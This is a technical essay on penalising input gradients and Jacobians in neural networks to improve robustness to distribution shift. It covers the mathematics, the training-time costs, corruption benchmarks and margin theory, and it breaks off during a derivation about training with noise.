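# Penalising input gradients and Jacobians to make neural networks robust to distribution shift

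## The penalty, and the shifts it is meant to withstand

A gradient penalty is an extra term in the loss that a neural network minimises during training. The term grows with the network's sensitivity to its input, so it is large when small changes to the pixels of a training image would change the output a lot. Training therefore pushes the weights towards a flatter function. Researchers have used gradient penalties for several purposes since 1991, including protection against distribution shift, which is any systematic difference between the training data and the data the model later has to classify, such as noise, fog, a new camera or a new place. They hope that a network with small derivatives will keep its predictions when the data change. Whether it does depends a good deal on which derivative is penalised and on the kind of shift.

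Replacing a single pixel can change a trained network's answer. Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017), in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, searched for such pixels in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each image has 1,024 pixels (32 by 32). On three common network designs, the search succeeded for 22.6%, 35.2% and 31.4% of the images, using only the network's output class probabilities.

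Predictions also flip under small changes that nobody chose to fool the network, whereas someone searched for that pixel and could give it any colour. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, report that shifting or rescaling an image slightly can change the prediction drastically. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built sequences in which each frame is a slightly rescaled copy of the one before. ResNet-18, a widely used image network, changed its top prediction between neighbouring frames 15.6% of the time.

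### The Jacobian and the input gradient

Write $x$ for the input, a list of $I$ numbers (3,072 for CIFAR-10, three colours per pixel), and $z = f(x)$ for the $C$ logits, the raw class scores that the softmax function turns into probabilities. The Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives of every logit with respect to every input value:

$$J_{c,i}(x) = \frac{\partial f_c}{\partial x_i}(x)$$

For a CIFAR-10 network it has 30,720 entries. If a small perturbation $\delta$ hits the input, the logits become

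$$f(x+\delta) = f(x) + J(x)\,\delta + O(\|\delta\|^2).$$

Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019), in *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*, base their argument for the penalty on this expansion. When $\delta$ is small enough, the last term is negligible and the Jacobian alone determines how far the scores move. The expansion does not establish how small $\delta$ must be, and turning one black pixel white may already be too large a change.

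The input gradient, $\nabla_x L$, is the derivative of the training loss on one example with respect to that example's input. It is a single list of $I$ numbers, and unlike the Jacobian it depends on the label. Each quantity gives its own training objective, averaged over the training examples:

$$L + \lambda\,\|\nabla_x L\|_2^2 \qquad\text{or}\qquad L + \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\|J\|_F^2$$

*Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (Ross and Doshi-Velez, 2017) penalises the input gradient of the cross-entropy loss. Hoffman and colleagues penalise the Jacobian. The penalty strength $\lambda$ sets how much flatness matters relative to fitting the labels. Setting $\lambda$ to zero gives ordinary training, and when $\lambda$ is very large, the best the network can do is ignore the image. Training with the input-gradient penalty takes one backward pass to compute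 the gradient and another to differentiate its norm with respect to the weights, which is why the method used to be called double backpropagation.

Some papers call both quantities "the Jacobian", which hides a real difference. By the chain rule, the input gradient is the transposed Jacobian times the derivative of the loss with respect to the logits. For softmax with cross-entropy that derivative is simply $p - y$, where $p$ holds the predicted probabilities and $y$ has a one for the true class and zeros elsewhere. So

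$$\nabla_x L = J^{\top}(p - y),$$

a relation that Varga, Csiszárik and Zombori (2017), in *Gradient Regularization Improves Accuracy of Disciminative Models*, work out step by step. The input gradient is one weighted sum of the Jacobian's rows, and the weights are the network's current errors.

With three classes, the first of them correct, an unsure network with $p = (0.4, 0.3, 0.3)$ has $p - y = (-0.6, 0.3, 0.3)$. A confident one with $p = (0.999, 0.0005, 0.0005)$ has $p - y = (-0.001, 0.0005, 0.0005)$, which is exactly 600 times smaller. If the two have the same Jacobian, the confident network's squared input gradient is 360,000 times smaller, so the penalty on it almost disappears even though its logits are just as sensitive to the pixels. This matters for shifted data because a large enough change can move the image out of the region where the softmax is saturated, and the predicted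 probabilities then become sensitive to the pixels too.

The Jacobian penalty discourages changes that raise all logits equally, even though they don't alter the prediction. Because the entries of $p - y$ sum to zero, such changes also leave the loss unchanged and add nothing to the input gradient.

Varga and colleagues found that penalties computed after the softmax fade during training and need careful tuning, so they recommend penalising the logits instead. Their own settings suggest that the logit penalty also needs some tuning. With weight decay, the usual penalty on large weights, its best $\lambda$ was at least 100 times larger for CIFAR-10 than for CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes. Without weight decay, the same value was best for both. With only 200 training images per class, the logit penalty raised CIFAR-10 accuracy on clean test images from 55.6% to 59.2%, while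 double backpropagation raised it to 57.5%. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, double backpropagation did very slightly better. Ross and Doshi-Velez also tried replacing $y$ with equal weights on all classes, which keeps the gradient from vanishing on confident examples, but plain double backpropagation gave their best results against attacks. The vanishing gradient is therefore a real effect, but it doesn't determine which penalty to use.

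Either way one needs a single number for the size of a vector or matrix. Four are in common use:

- The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute values of the entries.
- The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of their squares, the ordinary length of a vector.
- The Frobenius norm is the L2 norm of a matrix with all its entries strung out in one line.
- The spectral norm is the largest factor by which a matrix can lengthen any vector.

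The spectral norm is the natural choice for worst-case arguments, but differentiating it requires a singular value decomposition of every Jacobian. Sokolić, Giryes and colleagues (2016), in *Robust Large Margin Deep Neural Networks*, therefore use the Frobenius norm, which is never smaller than the spectral norm. The squared Frobenius norm is at most the squared spectral norm times the rank of the Jacobian. That factor is at most ten with ten classes, but could reach a thousand with the thousand classes of ImageNet, the standard large collection of labelled photographs. The L1 norm is looser still. With $I$ inputs and $C$ classes, it can be up to $\sqrt{IC}$ times the Frobenius norm, by an inequality that Hoffman and colleagues give, or about 175 times for CIFAR-10.

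### Flat at the training points, or flat everywhere

A Lipschitz constraint is much stronger than the penalty, which depends on the derivative only at the training images. A function has Lipschitz constant $K$ if $\|f(x) - f(x')\| \le K\|x - x'\|$ for every pair of inputs. For a differentiable network, this means that the spectral norm of the Jacobian is at most $K$ everywhere.

Sokolić and colleagues derive a bound on the gap between training and test error that requires the Jacobian's spectral norm to be small throughout a ball around each training image, reaching to the nearest decision boundary. They cannot compute the ball's radius, so in practice they penalise the Jacobian at its centre. Capping the product of the spectral norms of all the weight matrices would limit the Jacobian over the whole input space, but Varga and colleagues point out that this kind of cap may be far above the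 network's actual sensitivity.

If the gradient is penalised only at the training points, a network with enough parameters could be flat in a tiny neighbourhood of every training image and jump in between. Varga and colleagues tested for this by fitting a small network to 100 noisy samples of the curve $\sin(5x)$. The network was able to learn a staircase, and did so when they trained it on pairs of points 0.001 apart with equal values. With the gradient penalty, the fitted curve instead became smoother between the training points too, and at the best $\lambda$ the mean squared error fell about tenfold. With $\lambda$ at 10, the error was some 120 times higher than with no penalty, so too strong a penalty harms the fit. The experiment is one-dimensional, and its test points come from the same interval as its training points. It is therefore some evidence that the penalty works between training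 images, but very little evidence about images outside their range, where distribution shift tends to put them.

### Adversarial perturbations, common corruptions and natural shifts

By 2019, Hendrycks and Dietterich observed, "robustness" had often come to mean robustness to adversarial perturbations, small changes that an attacker tailors to one network so as to make it fail. The measure there is accuracy under the worst perturbation within a small radius. They proposed to measure something else, the average accuracy under damage that takes no account of the network:

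$$\mathbb{E}_{c \sim \mathcal{C}}\big[P(f(c(x)) = y)\big]$$

Here $f(x)$ is the predicted class, and $c$ is a corruption such as blur, fog or JPEG compression, drawn from a set $\mathcal{C}$. A network can do well on one measure and badly on the other.

In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) call a shift natural if the test set contains only unmodified images, and synthetic if someone altered existing images to test robustness. Common corruptions and adversarial perturbations are both synthetic by this definition. The natural test sets include ImageNetV2, which contains new photographs collected in the same way as the ImageNet test set; ObjectNet, which shows objects in a variety of scenes; ImageNet-A, which contains real photographs chosen because a ResNet-50 network got them wrong; and sets of neighbouring video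 frames that look alike to people.

The Taylor argument for the penalty fits some of these cases much better than others. An adversarial perturbation is a $\delta$ that is small by construction. A corruption also has a $\delta$, the difference between the damaged image and the original, but it can be large, as with heavy snow. Most natural shifts have no meaningful $\delta$. A new photograph in ImageNetV2 is not an altered version of any training photograph, so an argument about behaviour near the training images does not obviously apply to it. The penalty might still help if flat functions happen to rely on better features, but that is a different argument and needs its own evidence.

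Taori and colleagues evaluated 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions and found little or no transfer from synthetic to natural robustness, which is a reason for caution in applying results from one to the other. They also distinguished two measures of robustness. Effective robustness is a model's accuracy on the shifted set minus the accuracy expected of an ordinary model with the same clean accuracy. Relative robustness is the change in shifted accuracy compared with the same model without the intervention. The two can have opposite signs. Adversarially trained models, which learn from images altered to raise the loss as much as possible within a small radius, had an average effective robustness of 6.7 percentage points on one of the video sets, but for ResNet-50 the average relative robustness there was minus 8.5 points. The models lost less accuracy than expected between easy and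 hard frames, but their accuracy on easy frames was so much lower that they classified fewer hard frames correctly than the same model without adversarial training.

### How ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C work

Most tests of corruption robustness use the benchmarks of Hendrycks and Dietterich. ImageNet-C takes the validation images of ImageNet and applies 15 algorithmic corruptions to them:

| Category | Corruptions |
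|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse |
| Blur | defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom |
| Weather | snow, frost, fog, brightness |
| Digital | contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG compression |

Each of the fifteen corruptions comes at five severities, which makes 75 versions of the test set. Where possible, the corruption also varies between images, so each foggy image has different fog. CIFAR-10-C applies the same design to CIFAR-10. Four further corruptions (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation) are for tuning, because a researcher who picks $\lambda$ on the main fifteen will overestimate the result. For the same reason, the rules discourage training on the test corruptions, though they allow other distortions such as uniform noise.

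Mean corruption error (mCE) on ImageNet-C compares a network's error rates with those of AlexNet, a network from 2012. For each of the 15 corruption types, the network's total error over five severities is divided by AlexNet's, because some corruptions, such as fog, are harder than others, such as a change of brightness. The mCE is the average of these ratios, and lower is better. Relative mCE subtracts each network's clean error first, so it measures how much corruption increases the error. ResNet-50 has an mCE of 76.7%, well below AlexNet's 100%, but a relative mCE of 105%. It classifies more corrupted images correctly than AlexNet does, but its accuracy falls slightly more between clean and corrupted images. This difference matters for gradient penalties, because a method that lowers clean accuracy can improve its relative mCE without classifying any more corrupted images correctly. Corruption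 accuracy, the average accuracy over corruption types and severities, avoids this problem, but it doesn't show how much of a gain comes from better clean accuracy.

### From character recognition to a general claim

The penalty began as a way to improve performance on ordinary test data. In *Improving generalization performance in character recognition*, Drucker and Le Cun (1991) added a term based on the Jacobian to the usual training loss and called the algorithm double backpropagation. Hardware limited them to networks with two hidden layers. Around the same time, Simard and colleagues proposed TangentProp, which penalises changes in the network's output only along chosen input directions, such as the direction in which the input moves when an image is rotated slightly.

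Twenty years later, Rifai, Vincent and colleagues (2011), in *Contractive Auto-Encoders*, penalised the squared Frobenius norm of the Jacobian of an encoder, a network that learns features from unlabelled data. The penalty alone would favour a useless constant code, so the training also requires that a decoder can rebuild the input from the features. A digit classifier that started from these features had an error rate of 1.14% on MNIST, compared with 1.78% for one that started from a plain autoencoder's features.

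Gu and Rigazio (2014) then used the idea to defend against adversarial examples in *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples*. They formulated a penalty on the full input-output Jacobian but judged that it took too much computation, so they penalised each layer's Jacobian separately. On one MNIST network, attacks still succeeded every time, but the average distortion they needed rose from 0.084 to 0.107. The error on clean images also rose, from 1.8% to 2.3%. Hoffman and colleagues later argued that the layer-wise version restricts a network more than the full penalty does.

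Sokolić and colleagues did implement the full Jacobian penalty, in a paper published in 2017, again to improve ordinary generalisation. On MNIST, a four-layer network trained with the penalty on 20,000 images performed as well as one trained with weight decay on 50,000. Their exact method needs more computation with every additional class, so for tasks with many classes they too applied the penalty to single layers instead. A random-projection estimate of the norm made the full penalty practical for those tasks. Varga and colleagues had used this estimate, and Hoffman and colleagues later analysed it more thoroughly.

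In 2019, Hoffman and colleagues promoted the penalty as a generic way to increase robustness, whatever the architecture, domain or task, and called it especially useful against corrupted input data. This claim goes well beyond what the earlier papers had tested, which was mostly accuracy on clean data and resistance to adversarial attacks.

More recent papers change what is penalised. *DREG* (2026) returns to single layers and weights each layer's penalty by the slope of its activation function. The Frobenius norm treats all input directions alike, but two other papers, like TangentProp, penalise some directions more than others. *Shortcut Invariance* (2025) concentrates the penalty on directions that carry features that predict the label in training but not after the shift. *The Matching Principle* (2026) considers shifts that move the input but leave the label fixed, and summarises the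 directions of movement in a matrix $\Sigma$. Its penalty is the trace of $J\Sigma J^{\top}$, where $J$ is now the Jacobian of the network's internal representation. This penalises sensitivity most along the directions in which the data move most in deployment. When $\Sigma$ is the identity matrix, the penalty is again the squared Frobenius norm.

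## How the penalty is computed and what it adds to training time

For each batch of images, ordinary training runs a forward pass, which computes the logits and the loss, and a backward pass, which applies the chain rule from the loss back to the weights. A gradient penalty slows training because it adds a derivative to the objective, and that derivative must itself be differentiated. Measured slowdowns range from about 1.3 to 2.5 times when the Jacobian's norm is estimated rather than computed exactly. The penalty is used only during training, so it doesn't slow the finished network.

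### Double backpropagation

A training step with the input-gradient penalty goes like this:

1. Run the images forward and compute the loss $L$.
2. Go backward from $L$ to the pixels, which gives the input gradient $g = \nabla_x L$, and keep a record of every operation on the way.
3. Add $\lambda\|g\|_2^2$ to the loss.
4. Go backward from this sum to the weights, through the recorded operations of step 2 as well as those of step 1.

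Here is step 4 for a model with a single weight, where the prediction is $wx$ and the loss is $\frac{1}{2}(wx-y)^2$. The input gradient is $g = w(wx-y)$, which equals 2 at $w=2$ and $x=y=1$. The slope of the loss in $w$ is $(wx-y)x = 1$. Finding the slope of $g^2$ in $w$ requires differentiating the formula for $g$, which gives $2g(2wx-y) = 12$. With $\lambda = 0.1$ the total slope is $1 + 0.1 \times 12 = 2.2$, so the penalty more than doubles the gradient descent step.

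For a whole network, the same calculation reads

$$\nabla_w \|g\|_2^2 = 2\,\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial w\,\partial x}\,g.$$

The matrix of mixed second derivatives has a row for every weight and a column for every input value. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, with about 25 million weights and 150,528 input values, it would have nearly four trillion entries. Step 4 never builds it. It computes only the product with $g$, and that takes a few passes through the network. (With piecewise-linear activation functions such as ReLU these second derivatives are unreliable, which matters mainly for strong penalties.)

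Double backpropagation also uses more memory. Ordinary training stores each layer's results from the forward pass for use in the backward pass, but it can discard the backward pass's own intermediate results immediately. Double backpropagation has to keep those too, until step 4 has used them. This can roughly double the memory needed for intermediate results, which means smaller batches if the graphics card is already full.

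Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, count five network passes per batch for double backpropagation and two for ordinary training. The count doesn't depend on the number of classes, because the loss is a single number however many logits go into it.

### Why the exact Jacobian norm is impractical

A backward pass starts from one number and returns its derivatives with respect to everything that went into it. The Jacobian has $C$ rows, one per logit, so computing it takes $C$ backward passes:

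$$\|J\|_F^2 = \sum_{c=1}^{C} \left\|\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial x}\right\|_2^2$$

Computing the full Jacobian takes one backward pass per class, which is slow but possible with ten classes. With ImageNet's thousand classes, each batch needs a thousand backward passes where ordinary training needs one, and training then still has to differentiate the results with respect to the weights.

Storing the matrix also takes a lot of memory. For one ImageNet image of 224 by 224 pixels, it has about 150 million entries, or 0.6 GB at four bytes each, so a batch of 256 would need about 154 GB. *Model-Aware Regularization For Learning Approaches To Inverse Problems* (2020) reports that the Jacobians of ten samples took up 16 GB for a convolutional network. Processing one row at a time and adding up the contributions to the weight gradient saves memory but still requires the thousand passes.

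Hoffman and colleagues also derived a closed formula for the exact gradient of the penalty, which needs no sampling. It covers only fully connected networks, though they expected similar formulas to exist for other designs. Their main proposal, which other researchers adopted, was to estimate the norm.

### Random projections

Instead of going backward from each logit in turn, one can go backward from a random mixture of them. Draw a vector $v$ uniformly from the unit sphere in $C$ dimensions, for example by drawing $C$ standard normal numbers and dividing by the length of the result. The product $v \cdot z$ is a single number, so one backward pass gives its derivative with respect to the input, which is $v^{\top}J$. Then

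$$\|J\|_F^2 = C\;\mathbb{E}_v\big[\|v^{\top}J\|_2^2\big].$$

The factor $C$ comes from the unit length of $v$. The squared components of $v$ sum to one, so each averages $1/C$, and the square of a single projection is on average only $1/C$ of the squared norm.

Take two logits, two inputs and the Jacobian

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

whose squared Frobenius norm is $9 + 1 = 10$. A unit vector at angle $\theta$ gives the estimate $2(9\cos^2\theta + \sin^2\theta)$. At 0° this is 18, at 45° it is 10 and at 90° it is 2. Single draws can be far off, but the average over all angles is exactly 10.

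Implementations should follow the algorithm in Hoffman and colleagues' paper, which includes the factor $C$, rather than their formula for averaging several projections, which omits it. Without $C$, the same $\lambda$ gives a penalty ten times weaker on CIFAR-10 and a thousand times weaker on ImageNet, which matters when copying $\lambda$ from one implementation to another.

How noisy is one draw? Hoffman and colleagues show that the variance of the estimate, divided by the square of the true value, satisfies

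$$\frac{\text{variance}}{\text{mean}^2} \le 2\,\frac{C-1}{C+2},$$

whatever the network and the data. In the example above the variance is 32, so the ratio is 0.32, below the bound of 0.5. The bound is tight when the Jacobian has only one nonzero singular value, because then a draw can miss it entirely. For ten classes the bound is 1.5, so the standard deviation can be up to 1.22 times the true value. For a thousand classes it can be up to about 1.41 times, which is hardly worse.

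An error of that size would make the estimate useless for a single image's Jacobian, but training uses only the average over a batch. Each image gets its own random vector, so the errors largely cancel, and the error of the average shrinks as $(n_{\text{proj}}\,|\mathcal{B}|)^{-1/2}$, where $n_{\text{proj}}$ is the number of projections per image and $|\mathcal{B}|$ the number of images. For a batch of 100 images with similar Jacobian norms and ten classes, one projection per image reduces the error to about 12%. Three projections would reduce it to 7% but nearly triple the added computation. The estimate is also unbiased, so the remaining errors average out over thousands of training steps, like the noise from choosing random batches.

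Hoffman and colleagues compared one projection, three projections and the exact calculation on MNIST, using batches of 100. Test accuracy and the Jacobian norm on test images were nearly the same for all three.

That was with a fairly mild penalty. Cui, Yan and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizing and Improving Jacobian and Hessian Regularization*, trained ResNet-18 with much stronger ones. On CIFAR-100, the random-projection method's clean accuracy fell to 1.0%, no better than guessing, while networks trained with penalties on the spectral norm reached 37% to 38%. With a penalty ten times weaker, the random-projection method reached 69.9% clean accuracy but only 5.9% under attack, compared with 20% to 21% under attack for the spectral-norm penalties.

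Cui and colleagues blame the variance of the estimator, but they also note that its values are much larger than those of the other methods, so the same setting gives a much stronger penalty. The experiment doesn't separate these two explanations. Testing an exact Frobenius penalty at the same strength would have separated them, but it would have required a hundred backward passes per batch. Until someone runs that comparison, I would trust a single projection at mild strengths and check it at strong ones.

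*The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (Walker, Roddenberry and colleagues, 2026) fills the vector with normal random numbers and does not rescale it to unit length. The square of each component then averages one, so the factor $C$ disappears. The estimate is noisier because the vector's length now varies as well as its direction. In the two-by-two example, the variance is 164 instead of 32. With many classes, the worst cases of the two versions are almost equally noisy.

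Walker and colleagues also compared random vectors in the output space with random vectors in the input space, which means computing $Ju$ for a random change $u$ to the pixels. The output-space method can reuse the forward pass already run to compute the loss, whereas the input-space method needs another forward pass. In their tests of a fully connected network on MNIST, using a single output vector per image gave the best results.

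### Finite differences

Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness*, avoid differentiating the backward pass altogether. They compute the input gradient, divide it by its length to get a direction $d$, and take a small step of size $h$ in that direction. The rise in the loss gives the slope:

$$\|\nabla_x L\|_2^2 \approx \left(\frac{L(x+hd) - L(x)}{h}\right)^2$$

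The weight update treats $d$ as a constant, so the software doesn't need to differentiate through the steps that produced it. Because $d$ is the direction of steepest ascent, turning it slightly barely changes the slope of the loss along it, so the weight gradient is still correct up to an error that shrinks with $h$. In the one-weight model above, $h = 0.01$ gives a penalty of 4.08 instead of 4, and a derivative with respect to $w$ of 12.2 instead of 12.

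By a rough count, the method takes five passes: forward and backward at $x$ to find $d$, forward at $x + hd$, and backward to the weights from both points. This is no fewer than Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues count for double backpropagation, but existing software handles all five efficiently because they are ordinary passes. Finlay and Oberman found finite differences about 10% faster than double backpropagation on networks of the size used for MNIST and about 50% faster on CIFAR-10. To penalise the L1 norm, they replace $d$ with the signs of the gradient's entries, divided by $\sqrt{N}$ for $N$ input values. The result approximates the squared L1 norm divided by $N$, so here too a value of $\lambda$ from an exact implementation doesn't carry over.

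The approximation error may even be useful. Finlay and Oberman derive a condition under which no perturbation of norm $\varepsilon$ can change a correct prediction. Let $\ell(x)$ be the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the right class, which is negative when the network is right. The prediction is safe if

$$\varepsilon\,\|\nabla \ell(x)\|_* + \omega(\varepsilon) \le -\ell(x),$$

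where $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the norm that fits the attack (L1 if the attack limits the change to each pixel) and $\omega(\varepsilon)$ is the largest error of the linear approximation for perturbations up to $\varepsilon$. A small gradient is therefore not enough. The network must also separate the classes clearly, and the gradient must not change much nearby. A finite difference looks at a second point a short way off, so the penalty also discourages some of this change.

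In practice one can only estimate $\omega$ by sampling, so the resulting bounds are not guaranteed to hold. For one penalised CIFAR-10 network, the estimated condition gave an upper bound of 55.3% on the error at radius 8/255, but attacks raised the error to 58.7%.

The robustness results cover only adversarial attacks. On CIFAR-10, the stronger L1 penalty cut the error under attacks that change each pixel by at most 2/255 from 70.8% to 18.5%, but raised the error on clean images from 4.4% to 9.0%. A network trained on attacks of that size had an error of 16.8% under attack and 6.2% on clean images. Under attacks of up to 8/255, the penalised network's error was 58.7%, compared with 46.0% for a network trained on attacks of that size, although the latter had a higher error on clean images, at 16.3%. Finlay and Oberman call the penalty "competitive with adversarial training", which is fair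 for small perturbations but overstates the results for larger ones. The attacks included one that uses no gradients, so it is unlikely that the penalised network seemed robust only because its small gradients hindered gradient-based attacks.

Training ResNet-50 on ImageNet with the penalty took about 33 hours on four consumer graphics cards. At a perturbation size of 2/255, the top-5 error (the share of images whose true class is not among the five highest-scoring classes) fell from 90.2% to 52.8%. At 8/255 it was still 95.9%.

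### Spectral and nuclear norms

The spectral norm, the largest factor by which the Jacobian stretches any vector, is harder to penalise, but it can be estimated without building the matrix, usually by power iteration. This method starts from a random vector $u$ with one entry per logit, multiplies it by $J^{\top}$ and rescales it to unit length, then multiplies by $J$ and rescales again, and repeats. Each round brings the vector closer to the direction of greatest stretch. For the two-by-two example, starting from equal entries, the estimate is 2.86 after one round and 2.998 after two, close to the true value of 3. Training then penalises $\|u^{\top}J\|$ with $u$ held fixed, which takes the same kind of backward pass as a random projection.

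Multiplying by $J^{\top}$ is an ordinary backward pass, but multiplying by $J$ requires a forward derivative, which early deep-learning software did not support. *Sorting out Lipschitz function approximation* (2018) describes a workaround that computes the forward derivative from backward ones. *Exact Spectral Norm Regularization for Neural Networks* (2022) recommends penalising the Jacobian's spectral norm directly, instead of through the looser bound based on the weight matrices.

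Cui and colleagues replace power iteration with the Lanczos algorithm, which usually converges faster because it combines the vectors from all rounds instead of keeping only the latest. For Jacobians, the change made little difference. On CIFAR-10, both methods gave about 76% clean accuracy and 46% accuracy under attack. The matrix $JJ^{\top}$ has only ten rows there, so power iteration already converges quickly.

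Their timings are for a different penalty, on the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the input, which has 3,072 rows for CIFAR-10. On one A100 graphics card, an epoch (one pass over the training data) took 60.2 seconds with a single random vector, 89 seconds with two Lanczos rounds and 291 seconds with sixteen. Over the full training run, Lanczos took 120% longer than the random-vector method. They did not time training without a penalty, so the slowdown relative to it must be larger than the differences reported here.

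The nuclear norm is the sum of the singular values, 4 in the two-by-two example. Penalising it favours functions that respond to only a few directions of change in the input. Scarvelis and Solomon (2024), in *Nuclear Norm Regularization for Deep Learning*, avoid the singular value decomposition by splitting the network into an early part $h$ and a late part $g$. They prove that penalising

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\|J_g\|_F^2 + \|J_h\|_F^2\big)$$

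leads to the same minimum as penalising the nuclear norm of the whole network's Jacobian. The example shows why this can work. One can write $J$ as the product of two equal matrices with $\sqrt{3}$ and 1 on the diagonal, and half the sum of their squared norms is $\frac{1}{2}(4+4) = 4$. Other ways of splitting $J$ give at least as much, so training is free to find the cheapest.

Scarvelis and Solomon estimate the Frobenius norm of each part's Jacobian by adding a little random noise to that part's input and measuring how far its output moves. This takes one extra evaluation of each part and avoids computing the full Jacobian. The saving is greatest when the output is also an image. For colour images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, the full Jacobian would take up nearly 40 TB. They used the method to remove noise from images and to learn representations, not to classify shifted data.

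### Measured training times

The ratios below compare training with the penalty to ordinary training of the same network.

| Network and data | Penalty | Ordinary | Penalised | Ratio | Adversarial training | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | Jacobian, one projection | – | – | about 1.3 | – | Hoffman and colleagues, 2019 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Jacobian, one projection | – | – | about 2 | – | Hoffman and colleagues, 2019 |
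| ResNeXt-34, CIFAR-10 | Input gradient, finite differences | 2.06 h | 5.1–5.2 h | 2.5 | 10.8–12.1 h (seven steps) | Finlay and Oberman, 2019 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | Input gradient, finite differences | 20.3 h | 32.6–33.9 h | 1.6–1.7 | – | Finlay and Oberman, 2019 |
| Swin-B, ImageNet | Input gradient, double backpropagation | 0.749 s per batch | 1.848 s per batch | 2.5 | 2.943 s per batch (three steps) | Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues, 2024 |

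The lowest ratio comes from a tiny network, where fixed overhead such as data loading probably takes up much of the training time and makes the relative increase from the penalty look smaller. For ImageNet, Finlay and Oberman state that training takes only 50% longer, but the hours they report show an increase of 61% to 67%.

The claim that the penalty needs only 60% of the computation of adversarial training comes from timings on Swin-B, a vision transformer, which is a network that processes an image as a set of patches. Three-step adversarial training makes three forward and three backward passes to find a damaging perturbation, then one more of each to update the weights, for a total of eight. The penalty takes five passes, or 63% as many, but produces a network that is somewhat less robust to attacks. It takes about 2.5 times as much computation as ordinary training.

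Choosing $\lambda$ adds to training time because each candidate value needs its own training run. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues reduced training time by starting from a network already trained on ImageNet, which cut training from 300 epochs to 100, or from roughly three weeks to one on eight GPUs. To compare penalty strengths, they trained an already penalised network for 30 more epochs at each value.

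In unusual cases the penalty can shorten training. Walker and colleagues studied grokking, where a network fits its training data early but does well on test data only much later. On 1,024 MNIST images, with initial weights four times the normal size, the penalty cut this delay from 2,070 epochs to 329. Even if each epoch took 2.5 times as much computation, that would save more than half the computation. For a network learning addition modulo 61, the delay fell only from 265 epochs to 166, so the same increase per epoch would raise the total computation. Ordinary image classifiers rarely show such a delay, so the extra computation per batch is a better guide to how the penalty affects their training time.

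## What theory promises from a small input gradient, and where it stops

Four derivations connect a small gradient with robustness. They concern the distance from a training image to the nearest decision boundary, training with random noise, adversarial training, and the worst distribution close to the training data. All four use derivatives at the training images to predict how the network behaves nearby, so they hold only for small enough changes, and most of the common corruptions are not small.

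### Larger margins

The margin of a correctly classified image is its distance from the nearest input that the network puts in another class. Sokolić and colleagues relate it to the Jacobian through a formula that drops no terms:

$$f(x') - f(x) = \bar{J}\,(x'-x), \qquad \bar{J} = \int_0^1 J\big(x + t(x'-x)\big)\,dt.$$

Here $\bar{J}$ is the average Jacobian along the straight line from $x$ to $x'$. Replacing this average with the Jacobian at $x$ gives the first-order expansion.

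Suppose the logit of the true class leads the runner-up by $m$. To erase that lead, the vector of logits has to move by at least $m/\sqrt{2}$. Moving the input by one unit moves the logits by at most the largest spectral norm that the Jacobian reaches on the way. Hence

$$\text{margin} \;\ge\; \frac{m}{\sqrt{2}\,\sup \|J\|_2},$$

where the supremum runs over a ball around the image whose radius is the margin itself. With a lead of 3 and a largest norm of 5, the margin is at least 0.42. (Sokolić and colleagues print $\sqrt{2}$ in the numerator. That version fails even for a network that returns its two inputs unchanged.)

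Halving the Jacobian doubles this bound only if the lead stays the same. Dividing all the logits by ten makes both the Jacobian and the lead ten times smaller and leaves every decision boundary where it was. A network can therefore reduce the penalty by shrinking its logits, without becoming more robust. The cross-entropy loss discourages this shrinking because it falls as the lead grows.

Sokolić and colleagues derive their bound on the gap between training and test error from the margin. If every training image has a margin of at least $\gamma$ and the images lie on a $k$-dimensional surface, the main term of the bound is proportional to $\gamma^{-k/2}/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ training images. With $k = 10$, doubling the margin divides this term by 32. The idea is that the network correctly classifies any test image close enough to a training image of the same class, and enough training images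 will cover the surface.

This argument requires the test images to come from the same distribution as the training images. An experiment in the same paper shows how much that matters. A network was trained to recognise hand gestures made by six people. With 50,000 training images, replacing weight decay with the Jacobian penalty raised accuracy from 97.2% to 97.5% on new images of the same people, and from 45.1% to 46.8% on images of four other people. The penalty helped a little in both cases, but accuracy was still about 50 points lower on the new people.

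Training penalises the Jacobian only at the training images, so it also matters how well flatness carries over to other images, which seems to vary. In unpenalised networks with normalised weights, Sokolić and colleagues found that the largest spectral norm of the Jacobian fell with depth on training images but rose with depth on test images. Similarly, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, found that within single training runs on CIFAR-10, the average input gradient shrank on the training images and grew on the test images. The difference was larger for larger images.

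Neither result comes from training with a gradient penalty. On MNIST, Hoffman and colleagues report that the Jacobian penalty reduced the average Frobenius norm of the Jacobian on test images from 32.9 to 1.1, while weight decay reduced it to 4.6. So, at least for handwritten digits, the flatness extends to unseen images from the same source.

### Training with random noise

Adding a little Gaussian noise to each training image is a simpler way to make a network insensitive to its input. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, showed that it amounts to penalising the Jacobian. (Tikhonov regularisation is an older name for penalties on a function's derivatives.)

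Take a network with one output $y(x)$, a target $t$ and the squared error $\frac{1}{2}(y-t)^2$. Add independent noise of variance $\eta^2$ to every input value, expand $y$ to second order, and average over the noise. The terms that are linear in the noise average to zero, which leaves

$$\tilde{E} = E + \frac{\eta^2}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\|\nabla_x y\|_2^2 + (y - t)\,\Delta y\Big] + \dots$$

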